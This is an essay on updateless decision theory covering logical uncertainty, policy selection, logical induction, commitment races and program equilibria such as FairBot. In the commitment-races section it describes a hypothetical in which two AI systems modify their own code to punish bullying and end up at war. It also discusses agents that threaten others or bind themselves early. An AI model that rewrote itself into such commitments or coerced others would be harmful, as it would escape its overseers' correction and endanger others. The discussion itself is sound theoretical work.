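An agent has to look at a coin to find out how it landed, but it can find out by calculation alone whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd. Until it does the calculation, it has *logical uncertainty* about the digit, even though the digit follows from what it already knows.

Omega can play its game with this digit in place of the coin, counting odd as tails and even as heads. To show that it did not pick the digit to its own advantage, Omega can ask the agent to name a large number before explaining the rules, and then use the digit at that position. An agent that knows nothing about the digit assigns odd and even a probability of one half each, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. Then the agent calculates the digit and finds that it is odd. Its probability for "even" drops to zero, just as its probability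 for "heads" did when it saw tails. If it chooses by its new beliefs, it keeps its $100.

Thinking is therefore a kind of updating, so a theory on which agents shouldn't update needs a rule for whether they should update on their own reasoning. Ordinary probability theory can't supply the probabilities that Dai's function M needs for mathematical claims, because it gives every logical truth a probability of one from the start, even if no one could work it out. Demski and Garrabrant list *logical updatelessness* as an open problem. They want to combine Dai's theory, which relies on ordinary probabilities, with an account of agents that haven't worked out everything that follows from what they know.

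An agent can know the digit and still be updateless about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected to describing updateless agents as afraid of information, because they can learn anything and then respond as their earlier selves would have wanted. Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, agrees. An agent that adopted the paying policy before doing the calculation can use the digit to win a quiz and still pay Omega.

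But choosing a good policy also takes thought. An agent that first thinks everything through will know the digit by the time it chooses, while an agent that chooses in the first second may overlook something important. The agent can't solve this problem by learning everything and then deciding which results to ignore because, as Soto points out, that decision would itself depend on everything the agent had learned.

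### Agent Simulates Predictor

In *Agent Simulates Predictor*, a problem due to Gary Drescher, the agent loses money because it can think for longer. The problem is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The predictor can't run the agent's program to the end, but it can reason about the program in general terms. The agent can run the predictor's program in full, so it can compute what is in the sealed box before it chooses.

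Suppose the agent computes the prediction before choosing, without assuming anything about its own choice. It then does not regard the prediction as depending on that choice. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether the sealed box is full or empty, so the agent takes both. The predictor can work out that such an agent always takes both boxes, so it leaves the sealed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. Had it settled on taking only the sealed box without computing the prediction, and had the predictor been able to tell, the agent would have received $1,000,000.

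*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) includes Vladimir Slepnev's formal version, in which Omega and the agent both search for proofs. Omega uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but considers only proofs up to a certain length. It fills the box if it proves that the agent will take one box, and empties it if it proves that the agent will take both. The agent uses Peano arithmetic, a weaker set of axioms, but its proofs can be any length. It looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

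Since Omega's search is finite, the agent can reproduce it step by step and prove how it ends. If it ends with a full box, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and takes both. If it ends with an empty box, the agent finds no proof of either of the two larger sums but proves that taking both boxes yields $1,000, so it still takes both. Omega's stronger axioms give it a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so Omega leaves the box empty.

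The result changes if the two sides swap methods, so that the agent searches short proofs in ZFC and Omega searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. ZFC proves that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. The agent can therefore prove that Omega will predict one-boxing exactly when the agent takes one box, so it takes one box and receives $1,000,000.

As one commenter noted, the agent in the losing case can't prove from its axioms that Omega's axioms are consistent, so it has no proof that Omega's predictions are reliable and is arguably right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that this agent can prove that taking one box would yield $0 but can't prove that it would yield $1,000,000.

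Some people doubt that the problem is "fair" in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because the outcome also seems to depend on how complicated the agent's program is. In the discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, one participant answered by imagining a long series of such games, each with more computing power available than the last. A predictor that learns from the earlier games will eventually predict any settled policy correctly, whatever program produces it, so only the policy will matter.

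Dai saw no reason to set the problem aside even if it was unfair by some definition. If one theory did well on problems like this and another did well on the rest, an agent could work out which kind of problem it faced and use the right theory. Working that out also takes thought, so the agent would have to do it before computing the prediction. The problem also has a practical source, because Drescher is thought to have distilled it from the game in which two players each demand a share of $10.

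### Choosing a policy early

Dai had proposed a remedy in January 2011, in a text later included in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. His example is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between two UDT1 agents. Agent A must decide within 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation, while agent B has vastly more. B is likely to simulate A in full while working out the consequences of cooperating or defecting. Once B knows A's move, it does better by defecting whatever that move is, and if A can foresee this, A defects too. Dai called this "unintentional simulation" because B did not set out to learn A's move and gains nothing from learning it.

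In UDT2, the agent chooses which program to adopt and decides as it goes how long to think about the choice. B could then adopt a policy of cooperating before simulating A. Dai, who never defined UDT2 exactly, later wrote that he thought it handled Agent Simulates Predictor better than UDT1.1 but was "not as elegant as I hoped".

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) describes a similar method that can be stated precisely. Let *n* be the total time the agent has for reasoning, and let *f*(*n*) be a much shorter time that grows with *n*. The agent takes three steps:

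1. It reasons for the short time *f*(*n*) and arrives at early beliefs, P_f(n).
2. It considers a list of policies, each of which is a program π that takes the agent's later beliefs and returns an action. It estimates the expected utility of each one from its early beliefs, E_f(n)[U | π], and adopts the policy with the highest value.
3. It reasons for the full time *n*, arrives at later beliefs P_n, and takes the action π(P_n).

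One policy on the list is to think for the full time and then do whatever looks best, as an updateful agent does. Another is to pay Omega regardless of what the digit turns out to be. The agent can therefore use its later reasoning in most situations and ignore it in a few, but its early beliefs determine which situations those are.

With the digit of pi, the agent pays as long as it can't compute the digit within the short time. In Agent Simulates Predictor, it can't yet compute the prediction when it chooses its policy, but the predictor has enough time to follow that choice. The agent's early beliefs therefore link its policy to the prediction, and it chooses to take one box. If the predictor fills the box for any agent that is at least 95 per cent likely to take only one, the best policy is to do so with a probability just above 95 per cent. This has an expected value of almost

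$1,000,000 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $1,000,050.

The method also succeeds where some other approaches fail. Forced trials of its policies lead it to take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. It ignores the researcher who writes to ask for $100 million, because its choice of policy doesn't affect the probability of a scandal.

It fails in Troll Bridge, where a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of these forced trials. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only as a forced trial, and the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof of the claim would therefore make the claim true, so the agent can prove it by Löb's theorem, which also led to the agent's mistake in the five-and-ten problem. Demski concluded that the agent eventually stops crossing, however slowly the early reasoning time grows, because at some point that time is long enough to find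 the proof. Paul Christiano, commenting on the post, did not believe the argument, and Demski agreed that someone should check it more carefully.

The method doesn't specify how long the early reasoning should last. If the agent reasons for too long, it will know the digit before it chooses a policy. If it stops very early, it will pay in more versions of the game, but it will plan from worse beliefs. Suppose Omega's game depends on whether 57 is prime. To pay when the answer goes against it, the agent would have to plan from beliefs it formed before noticing that 57 is 3 times 19, and an agent that hasn't noticed this may be wrong about much else.

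Another of Demski's examples depends on when the agent learns that it exists. A creator wants flowers planted and runs an agent only after checking that it will plant them. Planting is bad for the agent, but never having existed would be worse. An agent using policy selection plants the flowers if it chooses its policy before it can infer that it exists. However, an agent that starts with sensory data or facts about itself may know that it exists before it chooses.

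Demski called the method a "dirty trick", though he knew of no other that solved so many of the problems at once. He also drew a more general lesson about counterfactuals, that is, what would follow from actions the agent won't take. The agent can assess them by going back to a stage of reasoning at which it did not yet know what it would do, and using ordinary conditional probabilities there. Different stages give different answers, and nothing marks one of them as correct.

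### Logical induction

The early beliefs in Demski's method come from *logical induction*, which Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI devised for reasoners with limited computing power. In a logical inductor's betting market, each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true, and the share's price is the probability the inductor assigns to the claim. The traders are programs that try to buy shares in true claims and sell shares in false ones before anyone has proved or disproved them. The market is reasonable if no trader can *exploit* it, that is, make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

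To see how this improves beliefs, suppose the market keeps charging 20 cents for shares that each pay $1 if a particular digit of pi, one that would take too long to compute, is a seven. About one digit in ten appears to be a seven, so a trader that sells these shares gains 10 cents on each one on average. If it can keep selling them indefinitely, its profits have no limit. A market that no trader can exploit must therefore move its prices towards 10 cents.

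This guarantee applies only in the long run. If the market prices its first million claims absurdly and then corrects itself, traders make a large but limited profit, and the market still counts as reasonable. The theory therefore guarantees almost nothing about early beliefs, which policy selection uses to choose a policy. Demski later wrote that UDT2 would need early beliefs that were at least good enough to recognise how poor they were. The agent could then adopt the policy of waiting. Ideally, its early beliefs would already contain every possibility that later reasoning might reveal, but he knew of no way to produce such beliefs.

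Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a different problem for an inductor that reasons for longer. An agent chooses between $5 and $10. A much more powerful predictor is ignorant only of one bit, which the agent knows. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward provided the predictor expects that it would take the $5 if the bit were 0. An agent that sees the bit is 0 has no reason to take the $5 unless it can choose using beliefs that leave the bit uncertain. But its market has already settled the bit's price, and the theory has no rule directing the agent to return to earlier prices.

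Other attempts to build a logically updateless agent had related problems. The design in *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* separates the process that derives logical facts from the process that chooses a policy. It fails because the agent is updateless about which logical theory is true rather than about the results of computations. Any consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic gives the same trillionth digit of pi, so this kind of updatelessness does not help the agent in Omega's game. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* offers a partial substitute for updatelessness, in which the agent reasons about what it would have achieved with a different strategy. But this reasoning relies on logical counterfactuals, which nobody has satisfactorily defined.

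### How much to think first

Soto and Demski tried to build a framework in which the agent keeps learning about logic while it decides. They wanted the agent to benefit from learning and still cooperate with the versions of itself that would exist if the mathematics had turned out differently. They also hoped for a tiling result, under which the agent would have no reason to bind its later self. They used logical inductors to represent the learning, but did not find a way to get the full benefits of both learning and cooperation. By Soto's account, they came away even more convinced that an agent has to give up some of one to gain the other. The work left open which results the agent should update on, a choice Soto calls a "free parameter".

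To get round this problem, Richard Ngo suggested adding a stage to policy selection, so that the agent uses its very early beliefs to decide how to use slightly later ones, and uses those to decide how to use its final ones. Soto replied that he and Demski had tried having many such stages. The extra stages better protect the agent from learning something too soon, but they also give more influence to its earliest and worst beliefs. Stuart Armstrong proposed that the agent look for muggings at the very start and decide on a response as soon as it finds one. Demski answered that the agent's beliefs at the very start are not good enough to recognise a mugging.

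Soto considers the problem unsolvable in general. To stop at the right point, an agent would need to already know which information it will be better off ignoring, or be lucky in its starting beliefs. He is more hopeful about particular cases. If an agent knew that the digit would be useful only in a quiz, it could resolve to compute it when the quizmaster asked and then forget it. People may also be able to identify whole areas of thought that are usually safe to explore. In unpublished work along these lines, the forum user Diffractor reports that updateless policies are not very hard to compute and do well in the long run, assuming there is not too much information that the agent would be worse off for learning.

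The same difficulty can arise with ordinary observations that an agent never planned for. *UDT1.01: Essential Miscellanea* discusses when an agent should defer to its past self's wishes and when it should leave a decision to its future self, and its author admits to being "still sorta confused".

### Updating on computations but not on observations

One LessWrong user, replying to Soto, proposed a compromise in which the agent would update on everything it works out but remain updateless about everything it observes. It would pay when Omega tosses a coin, because seeing tails is an observation, but refuse when Omega uses a digit of pi that the agent has computed.

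The user claimed that this has two advantages. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so it would not rush to bind itself before working out what others will do, as agents do in a commitment race. It would also still cooperate in the Newcomb-like problems that are common in real life. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, it would pay the driver, since arriving in town is something it observes.

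The compromise gives up the $4,950 from the game with pi. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent computes the prediction, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The user accepted such losses because they expected these problems to be rare. An agent that expected such a problem could also bind itself in some other way, for instance by building another agent to act for it. Soto answered that the agent would have to decide to do this before thinking much about it, so it might bind itself to something bad. He also thought games structured like the mugging might be common in bargaining.

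Soto's first objection to the compromise is that no sharp line separates observing from computing. He cites the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" that people can't cleanly separate truths that depend only on meaning from truths that depend on the world. Suppose the agent reads the digit from a calculator's screen. Under the compromise, the agent should pay Omega if the calculator counts as part of the world, since reading it is then an observation, but should refuse if the calculator counts as an extension of the agent's own reasoning.

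The user replied that the agent's design can settle this. If the agent has a prior over possible universes and a channel for receiving observations, whatever comes through the channel is an observation and whatever the agent calculates internally is a computation. This makes the line between the two clear, though perhaps not sensible, because an agent that had read the digit from the screen would pay Omega until it repeated the calculation itself. Another commenter defended the distinction by arguing that even an agent with unlimited computing power would need to observe a coin to know how it landed, because both results are consistent with everything else it knows. An agent is uncertain about the digit only because its computing power is limited, since the digit has only one possible value.

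Demski finds both sides of this dispute attractive. He still thinks agents should be updateless about ordinary facts and doubts that they should be updateless about logic. But he is uncomfortable treating the two so differently and suspects that they can't be cleanly separated.

Soto's second objection is that even if everyone drew the line in the same place, other agents might still gain by refusing to update on their computations. He would forgo this advantage if he were sure that everyone else would too, but agents that start with different beliefs may commit themselves before further thought brings those beliefs closer together. Still, he thinks it very likely that almost all thinking is mostly safe in practice.

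The user did not see why a few such agents would be a problem, and asked for a realistic case of bargaining in which being updateless about logic helps. The game with $10 is a simple case. An agent that updates on its computations works out that the human will write $9, so it writes $1. If it had fixed its demand at $5 before thinking about the human, and the human knew this, the human's best reply would have been $5. Demanding $9 in the same way would do better still, but if both players did that, neither would get anything.

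## When two updateless agents meet

An updateless agent does well in Chicken if its opponent is updateful. As before, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4.

### Against an updateful opponent

Suppose an updateless driver will see its opponent's move before making its own, and the opponent knows the driver's policy and makes the best reply to it. The driver has four policies to choose from.

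| Driver's policy | Opponent's best reply | Driver gets | Opponent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Go straight whatever the opponent does** | Swerve | 4 | 1 |
| **Do the same as the opponent** | Swerve | 3 | 3 |
| **Do the opposite of the opponent** | Go straight | 1 | 4 |
| **Swerve whatever the opponent does** | Go straight | 1 | 4 |

An updateful driver who sees its opponent's move does the opposite, because that is the best reply to either move. But an opponent who knows this goes straight, and the driver gets a payoff of only 1. A UDT driver compares whole policies and chooses to go straight whatever it sees. This policy would cause a crash if the opponent also went straight, but an opponent who knows the policy swerves.

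In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski says that UDT has an advantage over updateful agents in games like this. It can bully them and refuse to give way when they try to bully it. This assumes, as game theory usually does, that players can find out one another's strategies. Demski describes UDT as deciding "before" the other player because the other player treats UDT's policy as fixed and adapts to it, though UDT may not decide earlier in time.

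An agent can lose this advantage by thinking too much. In the comments on Demski's post, one reader claimed that nobody could exploit a UDT agent for thinking longer. It would swerve for a driver who had always been mad but crash into a clever driver who had made himself mad to win, so a clever driver would have no reason to try. Dai replied that this requires an agent to be updateless about its own reasoning, which nobody knows how to achieve in general. The reader then wrote out a version of UDT that searches for proofs of how much each action would yield. Dai said he would not swerve for that agent if it had enough computing power to simulate his decision, because it would work out that he was going straight. The reader agreed that the agent would then swerve.

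### When both can bind themselves

Now suppose both drivers are updateless. Each can bind itself to go straight before learning anything about the other, or stay open and respond to what it learns. The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from the literature, and it makes three assumptions:

- Binding is permanent, and an open driver finds out whether the other is bound before it has to choose.
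- An open driver swerves if the other is bound, and two open drivers both swerve.
- Each driver assigns a probability *p* to the other being bound, and this probability does not depend on its own choice.

A driver that binds itself gets 4 if the other is open and −10 if the other is bound. A driver that stays open gets 3 or 1. The expected payoffs are

binding: 4 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p* = 4 − 14*p*

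staying open: 3 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 3 − 2*p*.

Binding is better if *p* is below 1/12, or about 8.3 per cent. If *p* is 5 per cent, binding is worth 3.3 and staying open is worth 2.9. Two drivers who each think *p* is 5 per cent therefore both bind themselves and crash.

Each driver accepted what it thought was a one-in-twenty chance of a crash in order to get 4 instead of 3. Its arithmetic was correct, but it was wrong about the other driver, who was certain to bind. The drivers can't solve the problem by assuming that the other will bind. If both assumed this, both would stay open, and each would have done better by binding. The only probability that both drivers can assign to the other binding and be right is 1/12, with each of them binding one time in twelve. This is also how often each driver goes straight in the randomised equilibrium of ordinary Chicken.

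The assumption that two open drivers both swerve is questionable, because each would do better by going straight if it expected the other to swerve. If they instead played the randomised equilibrium, each would get about 2.83, and binding would be better for any *p* below about 9.6 per cent. Two drivers who put *p* at 5 per cent would therefore still both bind and crash.

The result depends much more on the assumption that one driver's choice is no evidence about the other's. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other is bound if the driver itself stays open, but an 8 per cent chance if it binds, because the two reason in similar ways. Binding is then worth 4 − 14 × 0.08 = 2.88, slightly less than the 2.9 from staying open. Two drivers who know that they run the same code would both stay open, since binding would guarantee a crash, but drivers who reason alike and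 don't take this into account would both bind and crash.

Anthony DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) makes the same general argument without the figures. If two updateless agents both refuse to base their demands on each other's, they are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken. The more each expects the other to swerve, the more reason it has to go straight, and nothing guarantees that they start with the same prior.

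DiGiovanni also explains why the drivers can crash even though both would have been better off avoiding it. Economists call a choice optimal *ex ante* if it is best given what the agent knew when it chose, and optimal *ex post* if it is best given what actually happened. Binding at a *p* of 5 per cent is optimal ex ante but disastrous ex post if the drivers crash.

Open-minded updatelessness, in which an agent revises its prior after thinking of something new, doesn't remove this danger. According to DiGiovanni, it can help an agent that made a bad commitment because it overlooked a fair way to settle the matter. But even an agent that has overlooked nothing may gain by not letting its choice depend on the other agent's. He still expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because fair demands are acceptable to more of the agents they might meet, but he objects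 to treating this as guaranteed.

### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes the general form of this difficulty. In a commitment race, each party gains by binding itself before learning what the other has done. Kokotajlo argues that "consequentialists" are especially likely to end up in one. He uses the word for agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions, so they do not care whether their present options result from someone's past malice.

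In his account, such agents are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they think will give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the other does. In ordinary life, concern for reputation limits this behaviour, since a child who hands over lunch money once can expect the bully to come back. Reputation offers less protection if the stakes are very high or giving in has little effect on later encounters.

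Here, an agent commits "first" if it does so before learning what the other has committed to, regardless of clock time. Each agent learns about others in its own order, so an agent created a century after another could still commit first.

Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an agent has an incentive to do it early, while it knows very little. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and is now glad he had no way to bind himself. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take most of a growing pot or leave it for the other. Both do better if they let the pot grow, but each wants to take it just before the other does. Similarly, agents as a group would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each can gain by committing sooner.

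Even defensive commitments can lead to disaster. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. They adopt slightly different rules for dividing gains, so a demand that one considers reasonable counts as bullying to the other. When they meet many years later, their commitments force them into war, though neither set out to exploit anyone.

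Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes even intelligent agents to commit before they are wise enough to foresee this and choose better commitments. Some object that people rarely carry out threats that would hurt themselves too. He replies that people find it hard to make lifelong commitments, while an AI system could make one by changing its code. He adds that people do fight and threaten one another, especially where there is no government to stop them. However, he is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

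A commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that a commitment is useless if the other party doesn't know about it. In Chicken, a driver whose opponent might throw out the steering wheel can put on a blindfold. If both drivers do this, neither gains by throwing out the wheel. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, because the driver can now act only on its prior. The driver hopes the other will notice and adapt. If each driver expects the other to adapt, they can still crash.

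*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) proposed a similar way to avoid information. It argued that an agent could easily resist pressure from others by not simulating them until it had made its own commitment. Four days after posting it, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thought the proposed solution might stop a small conflict between two commitments from escalating into a disaster, but no longer claimed that the race was easy to avoid.

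Kokotajlo later suggested that an agent could postpone only the dangerous part of its thinking. It could study bargaining and commitment races in general, but avoid thinking in detail about what particular hostile agents might commit to until it had found a strategy it trusted. Dai was less confident that a good solution exists even in theory. He thought it plausible that agents would try to win these races by making the best commitments they could as quickly as possible, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. He had also found a remark in a 2009 discussion that if an agent gains by computing less, and other agents reason in the same way, its decision to compute less may be evidence that they will too. This might discourage agents from racing to think as little as possible, but Dai found it a very awkward basis for deciding how long to think.

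### The least informed decision

Demski argues that UDT's way of choosing leads to this kind of race. A UDT agent does not want to look at any information until it has worked out how best to use it. It wants the option of moving first in every game, which in principle can never hurt, because the agent can use its first move to decide to wait. It wants everyone else to react to rules it has already set, but to choose those rules well, it has to understand how the others will react.

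Two agents can't both have this advantage over each other. Each tries to work out how the other's behaviour depends on its own, and has to do so before taking in the information that would help. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

Choosing a policy is harder than choosing an action, and the difficulty grows rapidly if each agent tries to respond to the other's policy. In Chicken, each player has two actions, so there are four rules for responding to the opponent's action, 16 for responding to the opponent's choice among those four rules, and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, for responding to a choice among those 16. An agent that wants others to adapt to its rule has to choose from these many options quickly, and the rule has to be simple enough for others to predict.

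Agents that follow other decision theories also have to choose at the same time as their opponents, but they can use past experience to estimate what an opponent will do. A UDT agent can adopt a policy that uses experience, but it has to select that policy with the prior it had before having that experience. Demski thinks this makes it worse at working out which equilibrium it is in. He sees a close connection with logical uncertainty, because in both cases the agent needs to learn something before it can choose well, and learning seems to require some form of updating.

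Cousin_it replied that no theory can produce the best player of every multiplayer game, because what works best depends on who else is playing. In Chicken, always going straight is the best policy against a driver who adapts to it, but it leads to a crash with a driver who also always goes straight. Demski accepted this, but said he was not looking for a strategy that beats everyone. In a single-player problem, decision theory can identify the best act given the agent's uncertainty, even though it can't identify which act will turn out best. UDT does not give him an equally satisfactory way to think about multiplayer games.

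### Separate veils of ignorance

UDT lets an agent coordinate with itself by going back to a single prior. In Dai's problem of the two numbered copies, both copies choose the same policy from that prior, before taking into account which number they have. Some moral theories use a similar idea for different people. They are based on the rules everyone would agree to behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing which person they would turn out to be.

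For this to produce agreement, people must have the same beliefs once they set aside what they know about themselves. Game theorists often make the *common prior assumption*, which says that players would assign the same probabilities if they had seen nothing, and disagree only because they have seen different things. The assumption is reasonable for versions of one agent at different times or in different situations, since they all share that agent's prior. Demski sees no good reason to make it for separate agents.

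Chicken can show what goes wrong. Suppose each driver considers what rule it would have wanted before learning whether it would be on the left or the right. It can choose among three rules: both swerve, only the left driver goes straight, or only the right driver goes straight. If both drivers would have thought they were equally likely to be on either side, both prefer the rule that both swerve, which is worth 3 to each. A rule that lets one side go straight is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5.

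Now suppose the driver on the left would have given an 80 per cent chance to being on the left, while the driver on the right would have given an 80 per cent chance to being on the right. For the left driver, the rule that left goes straight is worth

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4,

which is better than 3. The right driver makes the same calculation for the opposite rule. Each follows the rule it prefers from behind its own veil, and they crash. If both had given an 80 per cent chance to being on the left, they would both have chosen the rule that left goes straight. This would have favoured the left driver, but at least they would not have crashed.

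People often have similar beliefs because they have spent a long time learning about much the same world. An agent that plans from before it learned these things gives up some of what made its beliefs similar to others'. It also can't find out which prior the others are using without looking outside its own veil of ignorance. Demski suggests that agents might do better if they learned to construct a veil that accurately reflects the real possibilities. Their veils would then be more likely to match, but he is unsure how much this would help them coordinate.

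### How much to let depend on information

Soto describes a trade-off that both kinds of agent face. A driver that lets its action depend on what the other driver does can always avoid a crash, but the other driver can exploit this by going straight and making it swerve. If the driver's action doesn't depend on the other's, the other driver can't exploit it this way, but the two may crash.

Merely thinking about an opponent can also give an agent information that it would have been better off not using. A driver might work out from the payoffs that its opponent is likely to bind itself, and so decide to swerve. An opponent who can predict this reasoning has a reason to bind itself. If the driver worries about this from the start, it may bind itself before thinking any further, using whatever rough beliefs it has.

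Yudkowsky argues that an updateless agent need not avoid information unless someone deliberately punishes it for what it knows. This applies here too, since a driver can learn that its opponent has gone straight and still go straight itself. Soto accepts this, but replies that the agent must still decide whether its action should depend on what it learns about the opponent, and must do so before it knows whether that will help.

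Soto thinks no rule independent of the agent's prior can settle how much should depend on such information. In the binding calculation, a driver who puts *p* at 5 per cent should bind itself, while one who puts it at 10 per cent should stay open and respond to the other driver, even though both use the same theory. An updateless agent can choose a fully updateful policy if its prior favours one, but if its prior is badly wrong, its choice will be too.

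Yudkowsky and Soto disagree about whether very intelligent agents would avoid commitment races. Yudkowsky has said that these races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. He expects sufficiently intelligent agents to play in a way that gives nobody an incentive to outmanoeuvre them. Soto replied that greater intelligence does not always make a task easier. A stronger Go player finds it easier to beat a human, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. More capable agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a larger share. Soto thought it less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligent agents would settle on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

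Soto was also unsure which kind of agent would survive in the long run. An agent that acts on a risky prior may do well on average but be destroyed before it can collect its gains. Suppose a driver binds itself in twenty games of Chicken, each against a new opponent who really does have a 5 per cent chance of being bound. Its chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If payoffs add up across games, binding is still better on average, but not if the first crash stops the driver from playing again. But a driver who always gives way may lose most of its resources to others.

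### Rewarding a partner who plays fair

A commenter who discussed the problem with Soto proposed a way for an agent to use information about its opponent without simply giving in. The agent first looks for a joint plan it considers fair, and plays its part if the opponent does. If the opponent doesn't, the agent does as well as it can for itself while keeping the opponent's expected payoff slightly below what the plan would have given it.

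In Chicken, suppose the agent considers it fair for both drivers to swerve and get 3 each. It meets an opponent who is bound to go straight. If the agent goes straight with probability *q*, the opponent expects

4 × (1 − *q*) − 10 × *q* = 4 − 14*q*.

This is below 3 if *q* is more than 1/14. With *q* at 1/10, the opponent expects 2.6, so an opponent who knew about this policy in advance would have done better to swerve. The agent's expected payoff is 1 − 11*q*, or −0.1, compared with 1 if it always swerves for a bound opponent. If the policy deters opponents from binding, the agent rarely takes this loss.

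The commenter thought such an agent would have no reason to fear learning about its opponent, because it would not have to swerve if it discovered that the opponent was bound to go straight. The agent might also be a hypothetical that the opponent considers before deciding whether to bind itself. In that case, the agent's willingness to risk a crash could stop the opponent from binding itself.

Soto objected that the proposal assumes the opponent will adapt to the agent's policy. The opponent might instead have its own idea of fairness and punish the agent for not sharing it. For example, it might consider it fair to go straight while the agent swerves, and go straight whatever the agent threatens. The agent's policy then causes a crash in one game out of ten and leaves both worse off on average than if the agent had always swerved. Each side can justify its punishments by saying the other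 ought to adapt.

DiGiovanni raises the same difficulty for the general advice to commit to a fair demand and resist unfair ones. An agent following this advice expects others to adapt to its policy, but it does not adapt to theirs, to keep them from exploiting it. It cannot rule out that they are reasoning the same way. Even if both agents follow the same decision theory, they may understand the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence, so one agent's decision to be fair does not guarantee that the other will be.

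Soto accepted that the proposal might work well for many agents that actually exist, but denied that it could work for every prior an agent might start with. The commenter agreed that making it work for every prior was harder than designing one system and giving it a good prior.

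## How updateless agents might come to cooperate

An agent that will do its part in a fair plan only if the other agent does too needs a way to tell what the other will do. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, it can't see the other's choice first, because both players choose at once. But if the agents are programs, each might read the other's source code before choosing.

### Programs that read each other

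The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this possibility in 2004. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up, in which each player submits a program instead of an action, and each program receives the other's code as input. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

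The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium between these programs, though not in the ordinary game.

As Glass (2026) notes in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, the weakness of this method is that two programs can behave identically and still fail the comparison. One extra blank line in either program is enough to make both defect. Two people who had the same idea but wrote their own versions would get 1 each.

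### FairBot and Löb's theorem

In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues described *FairBot*, a program that looks at another program's behaviour instead of its text. FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. No such proof exists for a program that always defects (assuming that FairBot's axioms prove only true claims), so FairBot defects and gets 1 instead of the 0 it would get by cooperating.

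When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem to fit this description, but Löb's theorem leads the FairBots to cooperate. The same theorem led one agent to take the $5 bill and kept another from crossing the troll's bridge. Let C be the claim that both FairBots cooperate, and suppose that both use the same axioms and can search through every proof.

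1. Suppose C has a proof.
2. Each FairBot then finds a proof that the other cooperates.
3. Each therefore cooperates, so C is true.
4. The FairBots' own axioms are strong enough to support this reasoning, so they prove the statement "if C has a proof, then C is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms then also prove C.
6. C therefore has a proof, each FairBot finds it, and both cooperate.

There is no matching argument for defection. A FairBot defects only if there is no proof that the other agent cooperates. A proof that the other agent defects rules out such a proof only if the axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency.

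FairBots written by different people can cooperate, which the text-comparing programs can't. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, getting 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. Analyzing an arbitrary program is also much harder than analyzing another FairBot. Lin and colleagues point out that, by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can work out how every possible program behaves. Glass recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, and the three highest-placed programs ignored it and played at random.

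Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that programs could simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. To avoid simulating each other forever, a program can cooperate outright with a probability of, say, 5 per cent, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulation may contain another, but the chain ends after 20 programs on average, when one of them cooperates outright. All the others copy that choice, so both players cooperate.

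### Why repeated play brings many equilibria

Demski has another way of analysing FairBot, which is to calculate what two FairBots do in a series of imaginary rounds. In each round, "the other provably cooperates" counts as true if the other has cooperated in every earlier round. The first round has no earlier rounds, so the statement counts as true and both cooperate. They then cooperate in every later round for the same reason. Against a program that always defects, FairBot cooperates in the first round and defects in every later one. A program's move in the real game is the one it settles on in the imaginary rounds.

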